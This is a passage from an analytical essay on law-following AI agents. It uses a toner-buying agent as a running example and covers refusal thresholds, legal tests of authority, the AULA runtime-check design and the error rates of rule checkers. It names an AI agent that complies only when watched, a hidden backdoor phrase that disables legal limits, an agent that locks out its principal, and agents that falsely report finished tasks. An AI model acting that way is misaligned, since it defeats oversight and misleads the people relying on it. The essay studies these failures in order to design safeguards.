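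Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) call a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. *SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do, and cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively.

### What if the law is unjust?

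An agent that strictly followed the law in a dictatorship could help repress people. It might refuse to print banned leaflets, or it might report the person who asked for them. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this danger and list it as an open question.

A ban on acting as an enforcer, like OpenAI's, would stop the agent from reporting people on its own initiative. It wouldn't make the agent print the leaflets, and it wouldn't help much if the secret police were giving the instructions. In a dictatorship, the objection succeeds against any agent that takes its limits only from the law.

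The reply is stronger in a democracy, because the alternative is usually to let a company choose the values. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 generated pictures of German soldiers in 1943 that showed them as racially diverse, apparently because Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse. Many people saw this as a company imposing its politics. Elected legislatures make laws in public, and courts can settle what those laws mean, but nobody has the authority to settle a dispute about ethics. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that the law is enough by itself, and would let agents reason morally as well. They also accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for law to develop.

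### What if nobody knows what the law is?

Even a routine purchase, such as refilled toner cartridges, can be legally uncertain. Lexmark, an American printer maker, sold some cartridges at a discount on condition that buyers used them once and didn't resell them. Other companies collected the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. In February 2016 the federal appeals court for patent cases held that Lexmark could sue those companies for patent infringement. In May 2017 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, holding that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when the company sold it, even abroad. In Germany, a sale outside the European Economic Area generally doesn't end the patent owner's rights, so a refilled cartridge that is lawful in the United States could infringe a patent there.

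O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to handle such doubts. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. Or it could predict what a court would decide, as American federal judges do when they apply a state law that the state's highest court hasn't interpreted. The agent would have to leave some facts out of its prediction, such as the chance of bribing the judge or of getting a presidential pardon. And prediction fails for many rules that bind a government but never come before a court.

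Either method requires legal skill. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4, a 2023 model, applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Later models with access to statutes and case law should do better. But more skill wouldn't have settled the cartridge question in 2016, because the appeals court and the Supreme Court read the same law and disagreed. The practical solution for a firm that buys across borders is to state which countries' laws the agent must consider.

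### Who controls an agent that can refuse?

An agent that refuses orders it judges unlawful has a veto over the person giving them. This hardly matters when a manager tells an agent to buy toner, because she can buy it herself. It matters more in a ministry where agents do most of the work and nobody else can do it.

People other than the agent may also control when it refuses. The company that trains the model influences how it interprets the law. A single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country with one ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges should hear such cases instead. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and it is unsettled whether Congress could require government AI agents to refuse to follow such an interpretation.

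Refusal is a limited kind of power as long as the agent does nothing else. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. A designer can allow an agent to refuse to forge an invoice but forbid it to lock the manager out of the firm's accounts to prevent the fraud. An agent that refuses and gives its reason leaves the manager free to consult a lawyer, while one that locks her out has taken over her job.

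### Does the agent obey the law or only seem to?

A henchman obeys the law when it expects that breaking it would get its principal caught, so it would probably pass any test in which it could tell that someone was watching. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can be sure that an agent will behave the same way unobserved. They also worry about a hidden "backdoor", such as a secret phrase that switches off an agent's legal limits for anyone who knows it.

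O'Keefe and colleagues concede that present training methods don't give a strong guarantee against either problem. Their plan to test government agents before deployment therefore depends on reliable tests, which don't yet exist. A tester could give the agent the same task and the same chance to break the law twice, once when detection looks unlikely and once when it looks certain. A difference in behaviour would be good evidence of a henchman, but finding no difference would prove little if the agent recognised both tasks as tests.

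Some safeguards work regardless of the agent's motives. A payment server that rejects invoices without a matching order will stop a forged invoice whether it comes from a henchman or from an honest agent that someone has deceived. No server can check some other conduct, such as an AI tax inspector's choice of whom to audit, so investigators would have to look for patterns across many decisions.

### A narrow rule or a broad one?

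A designer could tell an agent to refuse only manifestly unlawful instructions, or to refuse any that are probably unlawful. An agent following either rule would refuse the instruction involving the forged invoices, since anyone of ordinary sense can see that inventing purchases to deceive the tax office is illegal.

The two rules give different results for refilled cartridges. Suppose that in late 2016 the manager told the toner agent to buy refilled cartridges that Lexmark had originally sold on the single-use condition. Under the broad rule, the agent would have refused, because the leading decision at the time treated them as infringing. The firm would have lost a saving that turned out to be lawful. Under the narrow rule, the agent would have bought them, because no ordinary person could call the illegality obvious. If the Supreme Court had then agreed with the appeals court, the firm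 would have infringed Lexmark's patents by using the cartridges.

How often each error occurs depends on how common unlawful orders are. Suppose an organisation gives its agents 1,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful. An agent following the broad rule correctly judges 95% of the lawful orders and 95% of the unlawful ones. An agent following the narrow rule recognises only half the unlawful orders but almost never mistakes a lawful order for a manifestly unlawful one.

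| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders refused | 10 | 19 |
| Unlawful orders carried out | 10 | 1 |
| Lawful orders refused | 1 | 49 |

With these invented figures, 49 of the broad rule's 68 refusals are mistakes, even though the agent is right 95% of the time. To apply the rule properly, the agent would have to account for most orders being lawful and demand stronger evidence before calling one "probably unlawful". The narrow rule causes far fewer interruptions but lets through ten unlawful orders, which would tend to be the well-disguised ones.

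In doubtful cases, an agent can stop and ask instead of obeying or refusing. The toner agent could refuse the forged invoices outright and send the question about the cartridges to the firm's lawyer. The lawyer's answer should be recorded under her name, so that someone is responsible if it proves wrong. The agent should ask someone other than the person who gave the order, because a manager who wants something illegal is unlikely to rule against herself. O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly let agents take some legal risk and consult lawyers in hard cases.

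The right threshold for refusing also depends on what happens if the agent is wrong. Waiting two days for cheaper cartridges does the firm little harm. An agent told to cut off the medicine that protects a prisoner's sight should refuse on much weaker evidence of illegality, because a person can still authorise the step later, but nobody can restore his sight once it is lost.

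## Which legal tests of authority can be turned into technical checks?

Checking that an invoice has a matching order takes no legal knowledge. Few questions about authority are that simple, and people often use one word for several of them. If Supplier A calls an order from the toner agent "valid", it may mean that the agent's credential was valid, that the order was within the limits in the firm's record, or that the firm had legally authorised the order.

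### What evidence does each claim need?

Suppose the agent accepts Supplier A's subscription on 20 December, at $40 a month for a year, and the firm later refuses to pay.

The credential was valid if the right issuer signed it, it was still in force, and the agent that presented it held the matching secret key. Supplier A can prove this with the token, the issuer's public key and a record of the token's status at the time of the order.

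The subscription order matched the recorded scope. To show this, someone needs the version of the grant in force on 20 December, the details of the order, and that month's spending before the order. Anyone with these records can repeat the comparison years later and get the same answer.

Whether the firm legally authorised the subscription depends on what people said, did and knew. A court would examine the manager's instructions, the firm's earlier purchases and the terms the agent received before accepting. It would then apply the test of reasonable belief, which the subscription probably fails. If Supplier A relied on apparent authority instead, it would need evidence of what the firm had led it to believe.

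FBT Gibbons suggests that if nobody can reconstruct how an instruction became an order, the loss may fall on whoever was best placed to keep the records. The toner firm should therefore store the manager's messages and the agent's stated reasons alongside the token logs.

An order can also fail the technical tests and still be authorised in law. If the manager emails the agent that it may use Supplier C this week, but nobody updates the record, the purchasing server will reject an order the firm wanted.

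### Sorting the tests

The table sorts the main tests of authority by what could answer them.

| Legal test | Question about the toner agent | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Would this order take the month's total above $500? | A deterministic check, given a reliable total |
| Period | Has 31 December passed at the firm's office? | A deterministic check |
| Listed parties | Is the seller Supplier A or Supplier B? | A deterministic check |
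| Signature | Did the holder of the manager's key sign this exact grant? | A deterministic check |
| Revocation | Has the firm recorded a withdrawal? | A deterministic check, if the record is reachable |
| Sub-delegation | May the agent appoint a helper, and is the helper's scope narrower? | A deterministic check for amounts, dates and lists; judgement for tasks described in words |
| Reasonable belief | Would a careful buyer think the firm wanted this substitute? | Judgement |
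| Good faith | Did the agent choose this supplier for the firm's benefit? | Judgement, with help from experiments |
| Purpose | Does the order help to keep the office printing? | Judgement |
| Proportionality | Is $60 for overnight delivery reasonable when one cartridge is left? | Judgement |
| Changed circumstances | Does the firm still have a printer? | A fact outside the system, unless someone records it |
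| Signer's entitlement | Was the manager allowed to make this grant? | A fact outside the system, partly covered by the firm's own records |
| Valid consent | Did the receptionist understand and freely accept the use of her number? | A fact outside the system |

A designer can sometimes replace a difficult test with an easier one. The firm could keep a register of its equipment and have the purchasing server reject toner orders when the register lists no printers. The server would then check the register rather than the office, so it would make mistakes when the register was out of date. Arkin's ethical governor makes a similar substitution for proportionality in war, but somebody still has to put numbers on civilian harm and military advantage and decide how to weigh them.

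In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) analysed the safety and security requirements in three sets of test tasks for specialised agents, such as an airline's customer-service agent. They found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the requirements with deterministic checks. Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple methods, mostly inspecting a request before a program accepts it. For example, one of the airline's rules forbids the agent to help if the customer has already flown part of the trip. When designers put this rule only in the prompt, the agent could cancel a flight that had already left. A program that looked up the flight's status would have blocked the cancellation.

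This is a good result for deterministic checks, but it covers only rules that someone had already written precisely for a narrow job. Hong and colleagues surveyed 80 such sets of tasks more widely and found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only general goals, such as not doing anything "unsafe". A manager's everyday instructions to a toner agent are probably closer to those general goals than to the airline's rule.

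Deterministic checks also raise false alarms when the record is narrower than what the user wanted. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) classifies the false alarms that fixed rules raised in tests with two models. On one benchmark, 15 of the 16 false alarms occurred because the user had approved the recipient in free text but the rule checked only a list, as with the order from Supplier C.

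### Open texture

Updating the list would fix the problem with Supplier C, but it wouldn't settle what "printer toner" means, because general words have clear cases and disputed ones. H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of law. His example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that such doubts are unavoidable because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they don't decide what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. In the toy car case, someone has to weigh the children's fun against the quiet of the park, because the word "vehicle" doesn't settle the question.

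Under the toner grant, a black cartridge for the office's laser printer clearly counts as toner, and a laser cutter clearly doesn't. Compatible cartridges, ink and printer drums are borderline cases, which the firm can settle by adding a sentence to the grant: "Compatible cartridges count as toner, but ink and drums do not."

Some printers, however, take a single unit that contains both toner and a drum. The new sentence both allows and forbids this unit, so it settles three doubts but creates another. The firm then adds that combined units are allowed. Next, Supplier B offers two cartridges with a spare drum for less than the cartridges cost alone, and the agent must either buy a forbidden drum or pay more for the cartridges alone. Each addition settles some ordinary orders, and the doubtful ones become rarer and stranger. They never run out, because suppliers keep thinking of new offers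 and the firm often has no view on an offer until it sees it.

The firm could end the doubts by forbidding everything that the list doesn't expressly allow. Every order would then have a definite answer, but some answers would be foolish, such as refusing the cheaper pack. Hart also recognised that a rule that settles every future case in advance will decide some cases before anyone has considered the issues they raise.

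The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. If local people wanted to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it would be a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is doubtful that the ban was meant to stop them. The toner grant has the same weakness. Buying two ordinary cartridges from Supplier A is as clear a case as the firm could write down, but the purchase would no longer serve the grant's purpose if the office had got rid of its last printer.

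A check based on counting can miss a rule's purpose in the same way. One rule in the insurance study required agents to change strategy after more than three identical requests. The rule was meant to catch agents stuck in a loop, but the check also flagged an agent that kept rereading a list of labels because it was adding labels between reads.

Some policies can't be checked perfectly even if every word is precise. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for models that can produce any finite text. A program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A $500 cap meets this condition. For a policy with no such algorithm, a program that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a real check would make mistakes. Open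 texture is a separate problem, because in a disputed case there may be no settled answer for an algorithm to find.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In November 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, published the most detailed attempt so far to combine legal documents with runtime checks. Their design is called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. For the toner agent, it would work roughly like this:

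1. The firm enters the agent in an independent registry, which ties it to the firm as the responsible legal person. The public entry shows that the agent is registered and whether anyone has revoked it, but not the firm's name. The registrar holds the name, and a supplier learns it from what the agent presents.
2. The firm signs a mandate that states what the agent may do, whom it must consult and when its authority ends. The mandate is a "smart legal instrument", meaning a legal document with clauses that a computer can evaluate. The agent is the subject of the mandate but not a party to it.
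3. The firm and each supplier sign a contract in the same format. It covers what their agents may ask of each other and can state who bears which losses.
4. A signed "legal envelope" travels with the agent. It carries a credential and a copy of the current clauses, so the checks still work if the registry is unreachable.
5. Before each act takes effect, a component outside the model, the "legal interlock", confirms that the running program is the registered one and evaluates the clauses.

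The interlock allows the act, denies it, escalates it to a named person, or forwards it to the server that holds the agent's live legal status. It then records the verdict, the version of the clause it applied and the time.

Blycha and colleagues aren't fully consistent about how to handle an act beyond the mandate. They say an act the contract allows but the mandate doesn't should go to a person rather than be denied automatically, yet in one worked example the interlock simply refuses a payment above the mandate's limit. If the toner firm wanted a manager to consider a $550 order, it would have to write that into the mandate.

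### Pairing prose with code

Blycha and colleagues pair each clause of ordinary language with a precise instruction that the parties have agreed to enforce. Lawyers often object that nobody can write "reasonable" or "in good faith" as code, and the paper's reply is that the code needn't restate the prose. In its example, the prose requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent", and the matching code requires it to call home five times in every 24 hours to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

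The toner firm might pair "Buy only what the office is likely to need" with a rule against any order that creates payments after 31 December. The second rule is deterministic, and clauses of this kind control the interlock's verdict. If a clause has no code, a "semantic evaluator" that the parties name in advance judges the act against the prose. The evaluator can be a person, a language model or a combination.

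The parties can also apply both kinds of check to one clause. Suppose the agent wants to spend $480 on cartridges a month before the firm replaces its printers. The code would allow the order, but the evaluator might flag it as possibly more toner than the office needs. The interlock could then refer the order to the manager. If the parties go to court, the prose prevails unless they agreed otherwise.

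Pairing answers the objection that reasonableness can't be written as code. It doesn't remove open texture, because the code can still allow an act that a court later finds unreasonable. An "allow" verdict is therefore good evidence that the order matched the recorded scope, but weaker evidence that the firm had legally authorised it.

An instrument can also bring in legislation and court decisions through a "legal context clause". The interlock can apply legal rules that someone has written as code. Sergot and Kowalski showed in 1986 that the British Nationality Act 1981 could be coded, including exceptions to its general rules. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that most projects to code legal rules are still pilots and concentrate on rules such as tax calculations and eligibility for benefits. A semantic evaluator or a person would have to apply any law that has not been coded.

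They also expect to train a model on the responsible person's past decisions. The model could deny an order or ask for another approval, but could never allow what the instruments forbid. If the manager had approved every compatible cartridge for a year, the model could propose a new clause for her to sign.

### Delegation, revocation and missions under AULA

Blycha and colleagues accept that the rule against delegating doesn't strictly apply to an AI agent, because the AI isn't legally an agent. They think the reason for the rule may apply more strongly, since software can create helpers faster than any principal could review them. The mandate therefore states in advance whether the agent may create sub-agents, how many and for what. Each sub-agent receives a credential no wider than its parent's, and the registry keeps the sub-agent's acts traceable to the firm after the sub-agent has shut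 down. They also mention limits on a group's total, which the toner firm would need to stop three sub-agents from spending $500 each.

When a manager clicks to approve a request in a chat program such as Slack, the click changes what the software can reach, but it may be unclear whether she had authority to approve the act or whether a supplier may rely on her approval. Under AULA, she would approve the request through a channel that the mandate sets up.

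The firm revokes the registered agent's authority by canceling its credential, which also invalidates every credential derived from it. The system notifies the suppliers' interlocks and records when the legal authority ended and when the agent stopped. A supplier that hasn't received this message can still rely on the old credential until it expires. The contract can provide that the message counts as notice to the supplier, which would limit apparent authority, but the effect of that term on outsiders may depend on new legislation.

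This design creates a risk by delaying revocation until any notice period in the supplier contract has ended. If the toner agent were sending an order every two seconds, its credential would keep working throughout that period, even though the law lets a principal revoke authority despite such an agreement. The firm should ensure that its contracts exempt emergencies from the notice period.

For military use, a planner writes a mission plan as an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with coded rules. The approval that military procedure already requires also gives the plan legal effect. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone flies in mountains where it is likely to lose its radio link. An onboard chip checks each manoeuvre against the plan and blocks any that break it. A recall can't reach the drone until the link returns, so its authority ends automatically at limits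 set in the plan, such as the edge of an area or the end of a period.

The most serious acts can require several approvals. An attack might proceed only if a commander's interlock and a legal officer's interlock both allow it. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a two-part bronze tiger from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander held one half and had to match it with the ruler's half before mobilising fifty or more armoured soldiers, unless beacon fires signalled an emergency.

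### What AULA leaves open

Blycha and colleagues admit that bad drafting could make AULA do more harm than good. The system would record the name of a manager who approves a request, but it can't ensure that she thinks first. Unless an act needs joint approval, the system discovers disagreements between the two parties' checks only after the act. Contracts also do little for outsiders whom an agent harms, and Blycha and colleagues consider how such contracts interact with the general law on negligence and agency the most significant open legal question. In war, the commander and the legal officer would still have to judge whether an attack distinguishes civilians from fighters and is proportionate.

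A firm could also avoid the system by using unregistered agents. Participating suppliers would refuse to deal with them, but others might not.

Much of the technology is unfinished. AULA has no formal specification or threat model, and it doesn't define in detail how an agent would present its authority to another organisation. Statements that AULA would prevent certain failures are design claims until someone proves, for instance, that authority never widens as agents delegate it. Further details are offered in confidential commercial discussions, which makes independent review harder.

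They list empirical validation as an open question. Simulations comparing AULA with present controls are running on a supercomputer, with results to come in a later paper. The closest evidence they cite is a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a layer of fixed rules around four language models that answered questions for public services in two Australian states. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored answers. However, the study covered only single answers, and its recommendations exclude agents.

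### Why most alarms can be false

Like the broad rule for refusing orders, AULA's semantic evaluators could raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose agents perform 10,000 acts, of which 100 are unauthorised, and an evaluator catches 95% of the unauthorised acts but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 297 false ones.

The check catches 95 unauthorised acts and misses 5. It also flags 3% of 9,900 authorised acts, which is 297. The manager therefore receives 392 alarms, and the share that are right is

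*95 ÷ (95 + 297) ≈ 24%.*

If she spends a minute on each alarm, she needs six and a half hours to find 95 real problems, and three out of four alarms are false. That workload can cause approval fatigue.

The result depends heavily on how common unauthorised acts are. If 19.2% of the 10,000 acts were unauthorised, as in AuthorizationBench, about 88% of the same check's alarms would be correct. A check that is precise in such a test may therefore raise mostly false alarms in routine work, where unauthorised acts are rarer.

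A firm could add another check with the same error rates. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results would be about as follows:

| Arrangement | Unauthorised acts missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5 | 297 | 24% |
| Two checks, with an alarm if either objects | 0.25 | 585 | 15% |
| Two checks, with an alarm only if both object | 10 | 9 | 91% |

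AULA's layers mostly work like the arrangement in the second row, since any of them can stop or question an act. This suits irreversible acts, while the third row's arrangement makes more sense for buying toner. Both gains shrink if the checks make the same mistakes, and at worst the second check only repeats the first. Blycha and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest using different models, methods and organisations for the layers.

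### How reliably do language models apply written rules?

A designer can ask the agent itself to follow the rules, or have a separate model check what it does. Hong and colleagues tested the first approach and found that when the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. On one set of tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, but a firm couldn't accept a 20% violation rate for its spending limit. Deterministic checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed as many tasks as before or more, possibly because an agent can learn from a refusal what went wrong and try again.

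In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested separate checkers on 2,643 invented actions by programming agents. The checkers judged the actions against rules such as one on permanently deleting data. Most of the checkers were "decision models", which answer a fixed list of questions with probabilities and write no text. Some of the actions were harmless but designed to look dangerous, such as moving a file to the Trash.

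With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight best models caught 85–90% of the hazards. For any single rule, they wrongly flagged only 1.2–2.7% of the actions that didn't break it. But they checked each action against 23 rules, and one false match was enough to interrupt the agent, so they interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. A toner grant with many vague clauses would have the same problem, because each clause that needs a semantic check adds false alarms.

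Beno then gave the models examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. With these examples, one model, Jev 1.14, caught 98.2% of the hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. On scenarios written later, it caught 95.6% of the hazards with the examples and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions. As with "printer toner", adding examples left much less room for dispute about what the rules covered but didn't eliminate it.

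Even the improved model would raise about 475 false alarms if it wrongly interrupted 4.8% of the 9,900 authorised acts in the invented example. Fewer than one in five of its alarms would be correct. Its false-alarm rate in routine work might be lower, since such work contains fewer harmless actions that look dangerous.

These figures probably overstate how well the models perform for other reasons too. One language model wrote the cases and labels, and another agreed with 99.9% of the labels without having seen them, so few of the cases can have been open to real dispute. Judges and lawyers disagree much more often about what is reasonable. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a product that uses such checks. Beno also didn't test whether an attacker could fool the models. On 20 long actions, ten of the models caught every hazard when they saw the whole action, but only about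 65% when they saw part of it.

A checker also needs better evidence than the agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Language models that read a record of the agent's work often accepted a confident closing message as proof. With the same amount of human review, simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language model. The study didn't test claims of authority, but a model that checks authority could make the same mistake. If the toner agent writes "The manager has approved this order", the checker should look for the approval in the firm's records.

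Those records can also be wrong or forged, and tests often don't check for this. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stop and resume actions when they should, supplies trusted information about which messages are authentic. It therefore measures how well an agent applies a policy, not whether it can recognise a false approval. The toner firm would have to test that separately, for example by sending its agent a forged email in the manager's name.
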